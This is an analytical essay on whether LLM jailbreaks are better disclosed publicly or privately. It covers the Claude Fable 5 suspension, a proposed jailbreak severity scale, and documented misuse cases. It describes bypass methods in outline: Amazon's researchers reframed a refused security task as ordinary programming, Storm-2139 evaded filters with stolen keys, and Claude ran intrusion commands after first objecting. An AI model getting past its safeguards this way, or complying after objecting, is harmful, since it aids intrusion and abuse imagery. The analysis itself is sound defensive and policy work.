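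WIRED confirmed the ban in *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis*. It had found forum members exchanging ways to get Google's Gemini to undress women in photographs. One user posted a picture of a woman in a sari and asked for a version in a bikini, which another user supplied. Reddit removed both posts after WIRED alerted it, as The Star (2025) also reported. A spokesperson said Reddit's rules prohibit intimate images made without consent.

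But Reddit banned the forum itself under a different rule, which forbids breaking the site or interfering with its normal use. It is unclear how the forum broke that rule. PiunikaWeb mentions speculation that jailbreaks might disrupt Reddit's data deals with companies such as OpenAI, but offers no evidence. The bikini images are a more likely cause because the events were so close together, although they fit the stated rule poorly.

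Reddit does not appear to have banned the subject altogether, since the forum r/ClaudeAIJailbreak was still active when Ackles and Whitson wrote about it in 2026. PiunikaWeb also claims that GitHub was removing jailbreak collections at the time, but doesn't name any.

The ban probably made jailbreaks harder for casual users to find, but some of the people who wrote them moved to Discord or decentralised platforms, according to PiunikaWeb. Outside archives also copy Reddit posts, and Shen and colleagues used these archives to collect their data. The developers lost a large public forum where they could read new jailbreaks and see from the comments which ones worked. An invitation-only Discord server is harder to watch, and if its members behave like the "Anarchy" users of 2023, they may ask one another to keep their prompts on the server.

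Removing images of real people is worthwhile even if the method used to make them remains available, because the image itself harms the person in it. It is less clear that removing a prompt helps once thousands of people have copied it.

### Does publicity speed up a fix?

The evidence on whether publicity brings a quick fix is mixed. Kumar saw changes within a week of giving prompts to a journalist. But Shen and colleagues identified five prompts that got answers to about 95% of forbidden questions from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest had been online for more than 240 days. Neither example shows what would have happened if the same jailbreak had been reported privately. A forum post also puts less pressure on a company than a call from a reporter, because the company can ignore the post without anyone noticing.

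The best evidence on this question comes from ordinary software. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and from SecurityFocus, the company behind Bugtraq, to study how long vendors took to release patches. They found that disclosing a flaw made the vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster. These findings support Schneier's claim about public pressure, though the source of the publicity seems to matter, since vendors were slower to release patches when the disclosure did not come from CERT/CC.

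The effect could be larger for AI models because developers can update a classifier quickly, or smaller because the people at risk are usually not customers who can demand a fix. There is no comparable study of how fast developers fix jailbreaks, and one would be difficult to do because developers often change models without announcing it.

Faster repair after publication does not mean that finders should publish immediately. Vendors fixed nearly all of Project Zero's findings before the deadline for publication, so a credible threat to publish can achieve much of the same speedup. Publishing immediately also gives the jailbreak to more people while it still works.

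### When publishing at once does less harm

A simple model of this trade-off has four quantities. Let *a* be the harm per day from people who already know the jailbreak, and *b* the extra harm per day once it is public. Let T_private be the number of days until a fix if the finder reports the jailbreak privately, and T_public the number if the finder publishes it.

Private reporting leads to a total harm of a × T_private. Publishing leads to (a + b) × T_public, because more people use the jailbreak but for a different length of time. Publishing at once does less harm only if

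(a + b) × T_public < a × T_private.

Dividing both sides by a × T_public and subtracting 1 gives

b/a < T_private/T_public − 1.

Suppose developers fix a jailbreak 30 days after a private report but three days after a public post. Publishing then does less total harm if it adds less than nine times the existing daily harm (30/3 − 1 = 9). If it adds four times the existing daily harm, the total equals 15 days of existing harm, compared with 30 for a private report. If it adds 20 times, the total equals 63 days.

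However, assuming a tenfold difference in speed favors publication. In software, disclosure made a fix two and a half times as likely. If publishing a jailbreak has the same effect, and the chance of a fix is the same every day, the average wait falls from 30 days to 12. The limit on b/a is then 1.5, compared with 9 for a tenfold difference.

| Situation | T_private | T_public | Publishing does less harm if *b* is |
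|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity brings a very fast fix | 30 days | 3 days | below 9 × *a* |
| Publicity speeds up the fix as much as in software | 30 days | 12 days | below 1.5 × *a* |
| Developer ignores the private report for a year | 365 days | 3 days | below about 121 × *a* |
| Publicity makes no difference | 30 days | 30 days | never |

If the developer would ignore a private report forever, T_private has no limit, and publishing eventually does less harm whatever the size of *b*, as long as it leads to a fix. This is the situation Schneier described. The finder doesn't know in advance whether the developer will ignore the report, but can find out by waiting a short time. Rain forest puppy's policy gave vendors five working days to reply. If a finder waits five days, hears nothing and then publishes, the wait adds five days of *a*.

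Waiting for a reply usually adds little harm compared with what a reply could prevent. If *b* is nine times *a* and a public post leads to a fix in three days, publishing at once results in total harm equal to 30 days' worth of *a*. Publishing after five days without a reply results in 35 days' worth. If the developer responds and fixes the jailbreak in ten days, the total is ten. With these numbers, reporting first is better if the chance of a response is more than one in five.

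At the other extreme, publicity may not get the jailbreak fixed at all. The two waiting times are then equal, the limit on *b/a* is zero, and no benefit offsets any harm that publication adds. This is the case for jailbreaks of open-weight models and, by Pliny's account, for many of Pliny's other jailbreaks. Pliny would reply that *b* is close to zero because attackers have other tools, but the model cannot show whether that is true.

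*a* and *b* are hard to measure. If nobody else has found the jailbreak, *a* is zero and publishing can only add harm. If it is already circulating in a private group, *a* may be large, and publishing may mainly inform the developer. Someone who finds a jailbreak seldom knows which is true, so the model is more useful for showing what they would have to believe to justify publishing immediately.

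The model also leaves out variants of the jailbreak, which often survive a fix. Suppose that in the 30-day and three-day example, a fifth of the daily harm continues for 60 days after either fix. That equals 12 more days at full strength in both cases, so the waiting times become 42 and 15 days, and the limit on b/a drops from 9 to 1.8. Surviving variants therefore weaken the case for publishing even if they are equally common after a private report, because publication has shown more people what to vary.

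Harm is also unlikely to be the same every day. A new post probably gets most of its readers in the first few days, which could be the three days before the fix. Other developers complicate the calculation, since a post may lead one company to repair its model while a slower competitor's stays vulnerable. The calculation also leaves out the honest users whose requests a hastily built classifier blocks.

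The most important thing it omits may be how a public release affects the developer's response to the next jailbreak. A developer embarrassed by one public post may answer later private reports faster, which would reduce T_private for everyone. Schneier's defence of full disclosure relied on that long-term effect. But developers could also come to treat outside testers as opponents and respond with stricter terms and more bans.

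## The Claude Fable 5 case: a public post and a private report

In June 2026, Anthropic had to answer two jailbreak claims about the same model within days of releasing it. Pliny the Liberator posted one publicly on X. Researchers at Amazon made the other in an unpublished report that reached the US government. Anthropic disputed Pliny's claim and kept the model running. Amazon's report led to a government order, a worldwide suspension and a new safety classifier.

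### From release to suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. On the same day it released Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive security work. The two share an underlying model which, according to Anthropic, finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. When Fable 5's classifiers detect a dangerous request, for example about cyberattacks or biological weapons, they pass the conversation to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the weeks before launch, internal and outside testers attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

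The next day, Pliny claimed to have "liberated" the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, psychological manipulation and explosives, and said the method used several AI agents. Pliny also released what was supposedly Fable 5's system prompt. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Faces Jailbreak Claims and Security Concerns* puts its length at 120,000 characters and dates the first reports of it to 11 June. Anthropic did not confirm that the text was genuine, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Releasing the genuine prompt would hardly have mattered, because Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not try to stop its models from revealing them.

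An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that some of the answers in the screenshots had not come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also reviewed recent use of the model and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to get genuinely dangerous content.

Readers of X couldn't check this, since a screenshot doesn't prove which model wrote the answer. Anthropic was better placed to check, because it keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks. Some of the answers could have come from another model even if Pliny faked nothing, because Fable 5 hands requests blocked by its classifier to Opus 4.8, which may still answer them.

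Amazon's researchers had meanwhile tested Fable 5, Mythos and Opus on open-source programs with known flaws and on new programs in which they had planted flaws. Willison (2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, describing the tests. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it did much of the same work when the researchers presented the task as ordinary programming and completed several steps by hand. In one case it also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

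After US officials learned of the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in several calls with them on Friday 12 June that the bypass was narrow. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Anthropic also told officials that other models could do the same things. At 5:21 that afternoon, the company received an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) calls the directive the first use of export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

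Pliny's post came two days before the order, but there is no good evidence that it caused the order. Anthropic and Axios both trace the order to Amazon's report. CyberScoop mentions that another security researcher's claim had reportedly also alarmed officials, so public claims may have added to their concern.

### The case for the order and the case against it

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, defended the decision on X. The Executive Brief's *White House export controls shut Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that Sacks wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that it acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing before about a threat to national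 security. The two accounts may describe the same few hours, since a company that thought the finding was trivial could easily object that a demand to withdraw its main product was unreasonable, and officials who thought it was serious could take those objections as a refusal.

Officials reasoned that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak Fable 5 within days, foreign adversaries could too. This is the rediscovery argument from software security, and it is reasonable if the bypass is easy to find. Semafor, citing unnamed sources, reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the bypass, though the evidence for that suspicion was unclear. Anthropic replied that the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

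The argument is much weaker if adversaries could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic later ran the tasks from Amazon's report on other models. Several weaker ones found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit, some several versions old, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this outcome, but if the results are right, the order kept foreign users away from only one of many models that could do the work.

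Moussouris came to a similar conclusion after reading the report, which Anthropic had given her. She said the company was not paying her, and Techzine reported that she believed she was the only outside expert to have read it. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents, because the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that software defenders ask every day. "All AI models need to be able to help defenders in exactly this way," she said. Kahn (2026) adds that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5 was more useful to defenders than the technique was to attackers. More than a hundred security experts called on the government to withdraw the order.

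Her objection is persuasive for the tasks in the report, but it does not show that Fable 5's other safeguards would have held. Someone who gets around a classifier for a harmless task learns something about it and might try the same approach on a harmful task. Officials had only a few days and could not know how widely the technique would work. That was a good reason to test it urgently, but it hardly justified a ban that came before the tests.

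Park (2026), relaying Wired's reporting in *White House Demands Anthropic Stop All Jailbreaks. Experts Say No*, writes that the White House wanted the model to resist every jailbreak before Anthropic could release it again. No developer could meet that condition. That same month, Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can hold against all possible prompts. The government eventually accepted less than full resistance.

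### The fix and its cost

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day. According to Paubox, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department and Anthropic had "worked closely" for two weeks to "analyze and approve Fable 5". *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce.

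Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body inside the Commerce Department, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, the new classifier fixed one weak spot rather than making an unsafe model safe. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, Fable 5 can still find the flaws described in Amazon's report. The classifier detects the request and sends it to Opus 4.8, which can also find those flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests.

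This repair also caused more false alarms during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not publish a figure. Around the launch, before the new classifier made switches to the weaker model more common, Anthropic had said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered one. An unknown share of the switches that did occur then were mistakes.

Individual complaints give some idea of the mistakes. 新智元's *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, mentions a user who lost access to Fable 5 for asking how many times the letter r appears in "raspberry". Kareem Carr, a biostatistician at Harvard, lost access after only telling the model what he did for a living. Neither complaint can be attributed to the new classifier, and Carr's probably concerns the biology safeguards. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes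 a similar experience after the model returned. Fable 5 switched the writer to Opus 4.8 while he was using it to look for recent research on jailbreaks.

Later testing suggests the safeguards worked well overall. FAR.AI measured how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help from four leading models with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for under $300. FAR.AI published these results in late July, so they apply to Fable 5 with the new classifier and do not establish what Pliny achieved in June.

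### Was either one a jailbreak?

The people involved never agreed on what to call these findings. Schneier, a security writer who had defended full disclosure two decades earlier, wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". Moussouris said that Amazon had merely seen "the model working as intended".

Anthropic changed how it used the word "jailbreak". In its reply to Pliny, it reserved the word for something that defeats the core safeguards and gives meaningful help with a serious attack. Two days later it called Amazon's finding a potential narrow jailbreak. On 30 June it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and put all those reported for Fable 5 by then in its minor category.

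The last definition is the most useful because under it a developer has to admit that its safeguard failed, though it can then argue that the failure didn't matter. Under the first, the developer can deny that there was a jailbreak as long as the result was harmless.

By that standard, Amazon's researchers did find a jailbreak. Fable 5 refused the direct request, but they got it to do much of the same work another way. Moussouris was really arguing that Anthropic should not have blocked such work. Anthropic partly agreed, since it blocks some routine defensive work only as a safety margin.

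Pliny's claim is harder to classify. An answer from another model is not evidence about Fable 5. Coaxing Fable 5 itself past a refusal defeats one safeguard, the model's training, but leaves the classifiers in place. According to Anthropic, the genuine screenshots showed only this. Pliny may have had better examples than the ones Anthropic examined, but the public evidence does not establish a jailbreak that gave anyone dangerous help.

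The label mattered because officials appear to have treated any jailbreak as a reason to withdraw the model. Asking only whether something is a jailbreak puts a repaired bug in the same class as step-by-step help with an attack on a power station.

### The two disclosures side by side

| | Pliny's post | Amazon's report |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Anyone on X | US officials and Anthropic, then one outside reviewer |
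| Evidence | Screenshots and an alleged system prompt | Tests on code with known and planted flaws, including one demonstrated exploit |
| Reaction | Anthropic disputed the claim and reviewed recent use | The government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended the model |
| Fix | None announced | A new classifier, 18 days after the order |

The private report seems to have achieved far more than the public post, but the finders had very different standing. Amazon is a major technology company whose cloud service sells access to Claude, and officials took its warning seriously. An anonymous hobbyist who had emailed the same report to Anthropic would probably not have set off a national security review. Amazon also had a test that others could repeat. Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models and Moussouris could judge them for herself, whereas Pliny's readers had only pictures of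 answers.

Amazon's report wasn't a normal case of coordinated disclosure either. The government had the findings early enough to act on them, and on 12 June Anthropic still said only that it believed the report was the basis of the order. It is unclear whether Amazon had contacted Anthropic before officials learned of the findings. By 15 June, Fortune had printed the technique's essential wording, with no agreed embargo, although nobody could use it on Fable 5 by then because the model was offline.

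The public post and the private report differed in too many ways for this case to show which route gets jailbreaks fixed faster. Anthropic could not sell its best model until the government was satisfied, so the speed of this fix is weak evidence of how it treats an ordinary report. The case does show that confidentiality does not guarantee a measured response. Amazon's finding was reported privately and was mild on the available evidence, yet it caused more disruption than any jailbreak a hobbyist has posted. A company that saw this might hesitate to pass its next finding to the government, although it could still tell the developer.

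The episode also gives hobbyists a reason not to exaggerate. When officials are prepared to withdraw a model over a jailbreak, a dramatic claim on X can have consequences its author did not intend, although Pliny's apparently had none.

### A scale for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of a shared way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. On 2 July it published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), the draft scale it had begun with its Glasswing partners, and the programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks opened alongside it. The scale is modelled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10.

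Anthropic's draft gives a jailbreak points on four axes:

- Capability gain (0 to 4 points) is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. A jailbreak gets the full four if it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- Breadth (0 to 2) is how many kinds of target or attack the same technique works on. One that works on a single flaw gets nothing.
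- Ease of weaponization (0 to 2) is how little effort and skill with AI models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability (0 to 2) is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

The point ranges come from 新智元's account of the draft. The points add up to a total from 0 to 10, which falls into one of five levels. The lowest, CJS-0, is informational, and the highest, CJS-4, is critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

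*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples of the most and least severe ratings. A publicly shared prompt that disables the model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack is rated critical, while a database attack of a kind that common tutorials explain is rated informational.

The total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but never lower. They can raise it if they think the jailbreak is more dangerous than its total indicates, for instance because it has already uncovered a serious new flaw in widely used software or becomes more dangerous when combined with another jailbreak.

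How much capability an attacker gains from a jailbreak depends on how many of the flaws the model lists are real, as well as how many it lists. If it lists a hundred and only three are real, the gain is lower because the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the three.

### What publication adds to the score

Suppose a jailbreak took months of specialist work to find. It gives attackers moderate help, works on a few kinds of task and needs some skill to use. In the first case, the finder reports it only to the developer. In the second, the finder posts it on X.

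| Axis | Reported in confidence | Posted publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (0–4) | 2 | 2 |
| Breadth (0–2) | 1 | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization (0–2) | 1 | 1 |
| Discoverability (0–2) | 0 | 2 |
| **Total (0–10)** | **4** | **6** |

The post adds two points although the jailbreak itself has not changed. The four levels above CJS-0 share ten points, an average of two and a half each, so two extra points will often but not always move a jailbreak up a level.

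Suppose that publication raises the severity by one level, and that one level means four times as much harm per day. In the earlier comparison, the extra harm from publication, *b*, would then be three times the existing harm, *a*. Publishing at once would still do less harm overall if it brought a fix ten times sooner, because *b* could then be up to nine times *a*. It would do more harm if it sped up the fix only as much as in ordinary software, where the limit was 1.5 times *a*. The factor of four is only an illustration, since Anthropic speaks of "several times", and a severity rating is at best a rough guide to daily harm.

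Publishing a jailbreak makes less difference if other people would soon find it anyway. Mitchell describes a middle grade for techniques that a tester could find with ordinary effort, so posting one raises its score by only one point. A technique so easy to find that it might as well be public already gets the top score, so posting it adds nothing.

The draft is inconsistent about easy techniques that someone reports in confidence. Anthropic gives the maximum score to anything very easy to find, but zero to anything a trusted reporter keeps confidential. Both rules could apply to a simple bypass like Amazon's in the days before the press described it. The first rule should take priority, because confidentiality only stops people from learning the technique from that reporter. Otherwise a developer could give a jailbreak a low score just because the first person to report it kept it confidential.

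### Why a jailbreak that adds nothing scores zero

If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however public or easy to use it is. Without this rule, a useless jailbreak could outscore a dangerous one. A jailbreak that works on the first try for every kind of attack and is widely shared on X would get six points even if it offered nothing beyond a search engine. One that gave expert attackers the greatest possible help, but was narrow, hard to use and confidential, would get only four.

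Anthropic illustrates the rule with three cases in which a jailbroken model finds the Log4Shell flaw, two set in December 2021 and one today. 新智元 gives the ratings. If an ordinary user had stumbled on the flaw just before it became public, the jailbreak would have been rated critical (CJS-4). If a specialist had used elaborate prompts to get the flaw from the model then, the rating would have been medium (CJS-2), because much of the skill came from the specialist. A jailbreak that led to the same flaw today would be rated CJS-0.

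The rule supports part of what Pliny says about published jailbreaks, because a jailbreak scores zero if open-weight models or search engines already give the same help. But the score applies only to one task at one time. A jailbreak that scores zero because it only finds old flaws could score highly the following week if someone used the same technique to find a new one.

By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would have been informational. 新智元 is too optimistic in concluding that Anthropic would never have had to take Fable 5 offline if the scale had existed. Officials would also have had to accept Anthropic's comparison with other models, and they issued the order after hearing the substance of it on the phone.

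### Who chooses the baseline

Capability gain is measured against what is already available, so whoever decides what counts as available strongly influences the score. A public, broad and easy jailbreak scores zero if the reviewer sees no capability gain, but seven if the reviewer sees a single point of gain.

The companies that wrote the scale also make the products it would rate. Resilient Cyber compares this to software vendors running their own system for scoring flaws, and 新智元 objects that Anthropic both writes the rules and benefits most from them. Gleave, whose non-profit tests models for several developers before release, says developers already dispute the severity of its findings and decide alone when to update their safeguards. A developer could use an official scale to make those disputes and decisions sound more authoritative.

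The baseline also rises as developers release stronger models. Anthropic's comparison for the Amazon report included five of its own earlier models. Each new release can therefore make jailbreaks of the next one look milder, even as the help available to attackers grows. Weak safeguards at a competitor could have the same effect. Anthropic does not say in the draft whether a rival model that anybody can jailbreak for $300 counts as an available tool. If it does, jailbreaks of other developers' models would be judged against what the least careful developer's model allows.

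Anthropic replies that any scoring method will be imperfect and that this one is an early draft. It has asked academics, companies, civil society and governments for criticism, and wants regulation that applies equally to all leading developers. It can also point out that Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is helping to write the scale, and that nobody may lower a score after calculating it. These are real concessions, but the ban on lowering scores does not help if the developer has already scored the capability gain as zero. An independent body that chose the comparison models and published the tests would address the objection better.

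0DIN, the third-party bounty programme, also scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, but it uses different criteria. In its *Jailbreak Evaluation*, 40% of the score depends on how many companies and models the jailbreak affects, and the rest on how flexible it is across subjects and how dangerous the answers are. Posting a jailbreak does not change its 0DIN score. CJS does not count reach across companies, so a jailbreak that works on six companies' models gets no more breadth points from Anthropic than one that works only on Claude.

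Resilient Cyber would prefer the work to move to an organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI flaws. Resilient Cyber's author is a founding member of the scoring project, so he is not neutral, but his comparison with CVSS is useful. For years, US agencies used CVSS scores to decide which flaws to fix first, although the scores did not reflect whether anyone was exploiting a flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced that approach with one that does. CJS has no axis for actual misuse either, though reviewers can raise a score for other reasons and Anthropic reserves its fastest response for jailbreaks that are already causing serious damage.

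By November 2026, the idea had spread beyond Glasswing. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers, proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resembles Anthropic's approach. An industry-wide system would make it harder for one company to choose a convenient baseline for its own model, but the developers would still be grading themselves.

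## Whether published jailbreaks have caused measurable harm

None of the best-documented misuse cases of the past two years proves that a published jailbreak caused harm that would not have happened without it. The cases that come closest involve sexual images of real people. One hacker got past Claude's safeguards and broke into government networks, but wrote the prompts rather than using a published jailbreak. Former members of a terrorist group say they were trained to jailbreak chatbots, but they learned from private contacts.

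### What a case would have to establish

Anyone who blames an injury on a published jailbreak has to establish five links:

- Somebody posted the jailbreak where strangers could find it.
- The person who did the harm used that jailbreak or a version of it.
- The model gave an answer that it would otherwise have refused.
- That answer contributed to an injury, which may be physical, financial or a loss of privacy.
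- The person could not easily have got the same help elsewhere.

In May 2025, a 16-year-old in Finland stabbed classmates after writing a manifesto with ChatGPT's help, DW reported. ChatGPT's help with the manifesto does not by itself show that anyone bypassed a safeguard.

The last link is the hardest to establish because it depends on what the attacker would have done without the post. How much the post helped is also a matter of degree. It added almost nothing if the attacker could have found another tool in five minutes, but if the alternative would have taken a month to learn, the post saved that month and may have tempted someone who would never have put in the work.

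### Sexual images of real people

In late July 2024, Microsoft noticed that somebody was using its customers' API keys (codes that give a program access to a paid service) to make prohibited images with DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The company sued that December. Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) names four people and alleges that the group made thousands of harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and describes three roles. Creators wrote the tools, providers adapted and supplied them, often for payment, and users made the images.

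The group put its main tool on a public web page. According to Microsoft, people with little skill could use it without writing code, and it helped its makers learn how to avoid the service's content filters. Microsoft identified, by online name, four users who allegedly made intimate images of celebrities. Three others gained access but do not appear to have made anything prohibited. If Microsoft can prove all this, the case comes close to establishing the first four links.

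The Microsoft case is weaker evidence about the prompts that hobbyists post. The network used stolen keys, so the images depended on theft as well as on a way past the filters. The users might also have turned to other image generators, since people can download some of them and run them without a company's filters. Microsoft did not need to rule this out, because it was suing over matters such as unauthorised access to its computers.

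The Gemini bikini pictures that WIRED found on r/ChatGPTJailbreak have a more direct connection to hobbyists, because members shared them in that public forum. The images themselves harm the people they depict. It is still unclear whether the person who edited the photograph of the woman in a sari used a tip from the forum, or whether Gemini would have refused a plain request.

A determined person could also have used an app made for undressing people in photographs, but it is easier to use a free chatbot, as millions of people already do, than to find and pay for one of those apps. A posted tip probably matters most in cases like this, because the person who copies it needs no skill and the harm is done as soon as the image exists.

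### Criminal hackers

A Russian-speaking criminal known as Trim published jailbreaks for other criminals. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes a guide to getting past Claude Opus's safeguards, which Trim posted on a Russian-language crime forum on 13 March 2026. (Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* gives the date as 31 March.) Another member replied in detail, confirming that the methods worked. Trim was new to the forum and wanted to build a reputation, a motive that some hobbyists share. On 21 June Trim returned with a product that scans websites for weaknesses and offered the first 50 testers free access.

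There was certainly a public post, and at least one other person seems to have tried the methods. But Maor, of the security company Cato Networks, names no victim, and much of the product consists of ordinary scanning programs that defenders also use.

Trim claimed that the product used a modified version of a leaked system prompt from Claude Fable 5. Pliny had posted a supposed copy of that prompt about ten days earlier, so a criminal's tool may have used text from a hobbyist's post. But Pliny's text may not have been genuine, and Cyber Security News advised caution about Trim's claim.

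Even if the claim is true, the prompt may not have helped much. Anthropic relies heavily on separate classifiers to stop Fable 5 from writing malware, though Maor calls a system prompt the main safeguard. Anthropic also publishes its system prompts. Trim's product ran on an older model, Opus 4.8.

thenote.app's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* relays research by the security company TrendAI on another Russian-speaking criminal, "bandcampro", who did have a victim, a dental clinic. In more than 200 sessions between 19 March and 21 April 2026, bandcampro used a jailbroken version of Google's command-line AI agent to run a system that controlled eight computers in the clinic, and got into the clinic's database. It is unclear where the jailbreak came from.

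The damage was greater in Mexico, where an unknown hacker used Claude to break into government networks. Schneier on Security's *Claude Used to Hack Mexican Government* quotes the findings of Gambit Security, an Israeli start-up. Claude at first warned the hacker about malicious intent, then eventually complied and ran thousands of commands on the networks. The case is good evidence of harm after an initial objection, but the hacker wrote the prompts, in Spanish, so it does not involve a published jailbreak.

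The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, includes OpenAI's statement that the hacker behind the same breaches had also tried its models and that they had refused. At least one obvious substitute for Claude therefore failed, although the hacker did not need it once Claude complied.

People who write their own prompts may still have got the idea from public examples. Even complete logs would not settle this, because they don't record what someone had read before typing a prompt.

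### Jailbreak training inside Boko Haram

Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, conducted 57 interviews with 27 former members of the jihadist group Boko Haram in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* summarises her findings. Both of the group's factions used leading chatbots to work on explosives, repair weapons, and plan and review attacks. Former members said foreign jihadists visited one faction's camps between 2023 and 2025, brought laptops, and taught selected commanders to write prompts and jailbreak the models. About 30 to 50 people attended one session.

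The chatbots refused some requests, but trained users found ways around the refusals. They could also ask the trainers for help, or switch to another account if a developer blocked theirs. The interviews are therefore strong evidence that an organised group used jailbreaks on purpose. They don't show whether the trainers copied the jailbreaks from public forums, bought them or developed them. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* says that Islamic State has reportedly offered such training since 2023. Hobbyists were already sharing hundreds of jailbreaks by then, so the trainers' jailbreaks could have come from public sources.

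Evidence of injury is less specific. One former Boko Haram member said that a chatbot's advice had made the group's bombs more powerful. Another said the group had learned to send 20 fighters on some missions where it had once sent 200. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that it enabled attacks that were otherwise impossible. Some of the requests were for general information that a chatbot might have given without a jailbreak. In one case with a known death toll, The Decoder reports that 18 of the group's own fighters died while practising motorcycle jumps that the group had used AI to copy from a film.

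Reports also give different dates for Juelich's interviews. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) dates them to 2023 and 2024, with some in 2025, while the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates them to 2025 and 2026. The dates matter because safeguards changed a great deal in those years, and Juelich did not test whether the group's methods still work against the latest ones.

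### How complete the cases are

The table grades each case by the five links. "Unknown" means that the public evidence doesn't settle the point.

| Case | Public post | Harmful user relied on it | Model would have refused | Injury | No easy substitute | Origin of technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm-2139 | Yes, a tool | Alleged | Alleged | Alleged, intimate images | Unknown | Publicly shared tool |
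| Gemini bikini images | Yes | Probable | Probable | Yes | Doubtful | Public forum |
| Trim | Yes, on a crime forum | One member confirmed the methods | Claimed | None named | No, Trim listed several | Criminal's own, perhaps with a leaked prompt |
| Dental clinic | Unknown | Unknown | Probable | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| Mexican government | No | No | Probable, the model objected at first | Yes | Unknown, though OpenAI's models refused | Hacker's own |
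| Boko Haram | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, for some requests | Described, but not measured | Unknown | Private trainers, whose source is unknown |

Apart from the cases involving sexual images, no case has both a clear public post and a known victim. Better investigation might find the missing post or victim in some cases. But one would also expect this pattern if people capable of serious harm seldom need a published jailbreak.

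### Misuse that doesn't need a published jailbreak

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they are weak evidence of how common each kind of misuse is, but they show that there are many routes to misuse other than published jailbreaks.

One French-speaking activist targeted 42 organisations, mainly political parties, media and think tanks in Europe, and broke into at least 14. The activist took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions. The operation ran entirely on stolen API keys and used a public framework for AI-driven hacking. The attacker was helped by published attack software rather than a published jailbreak.

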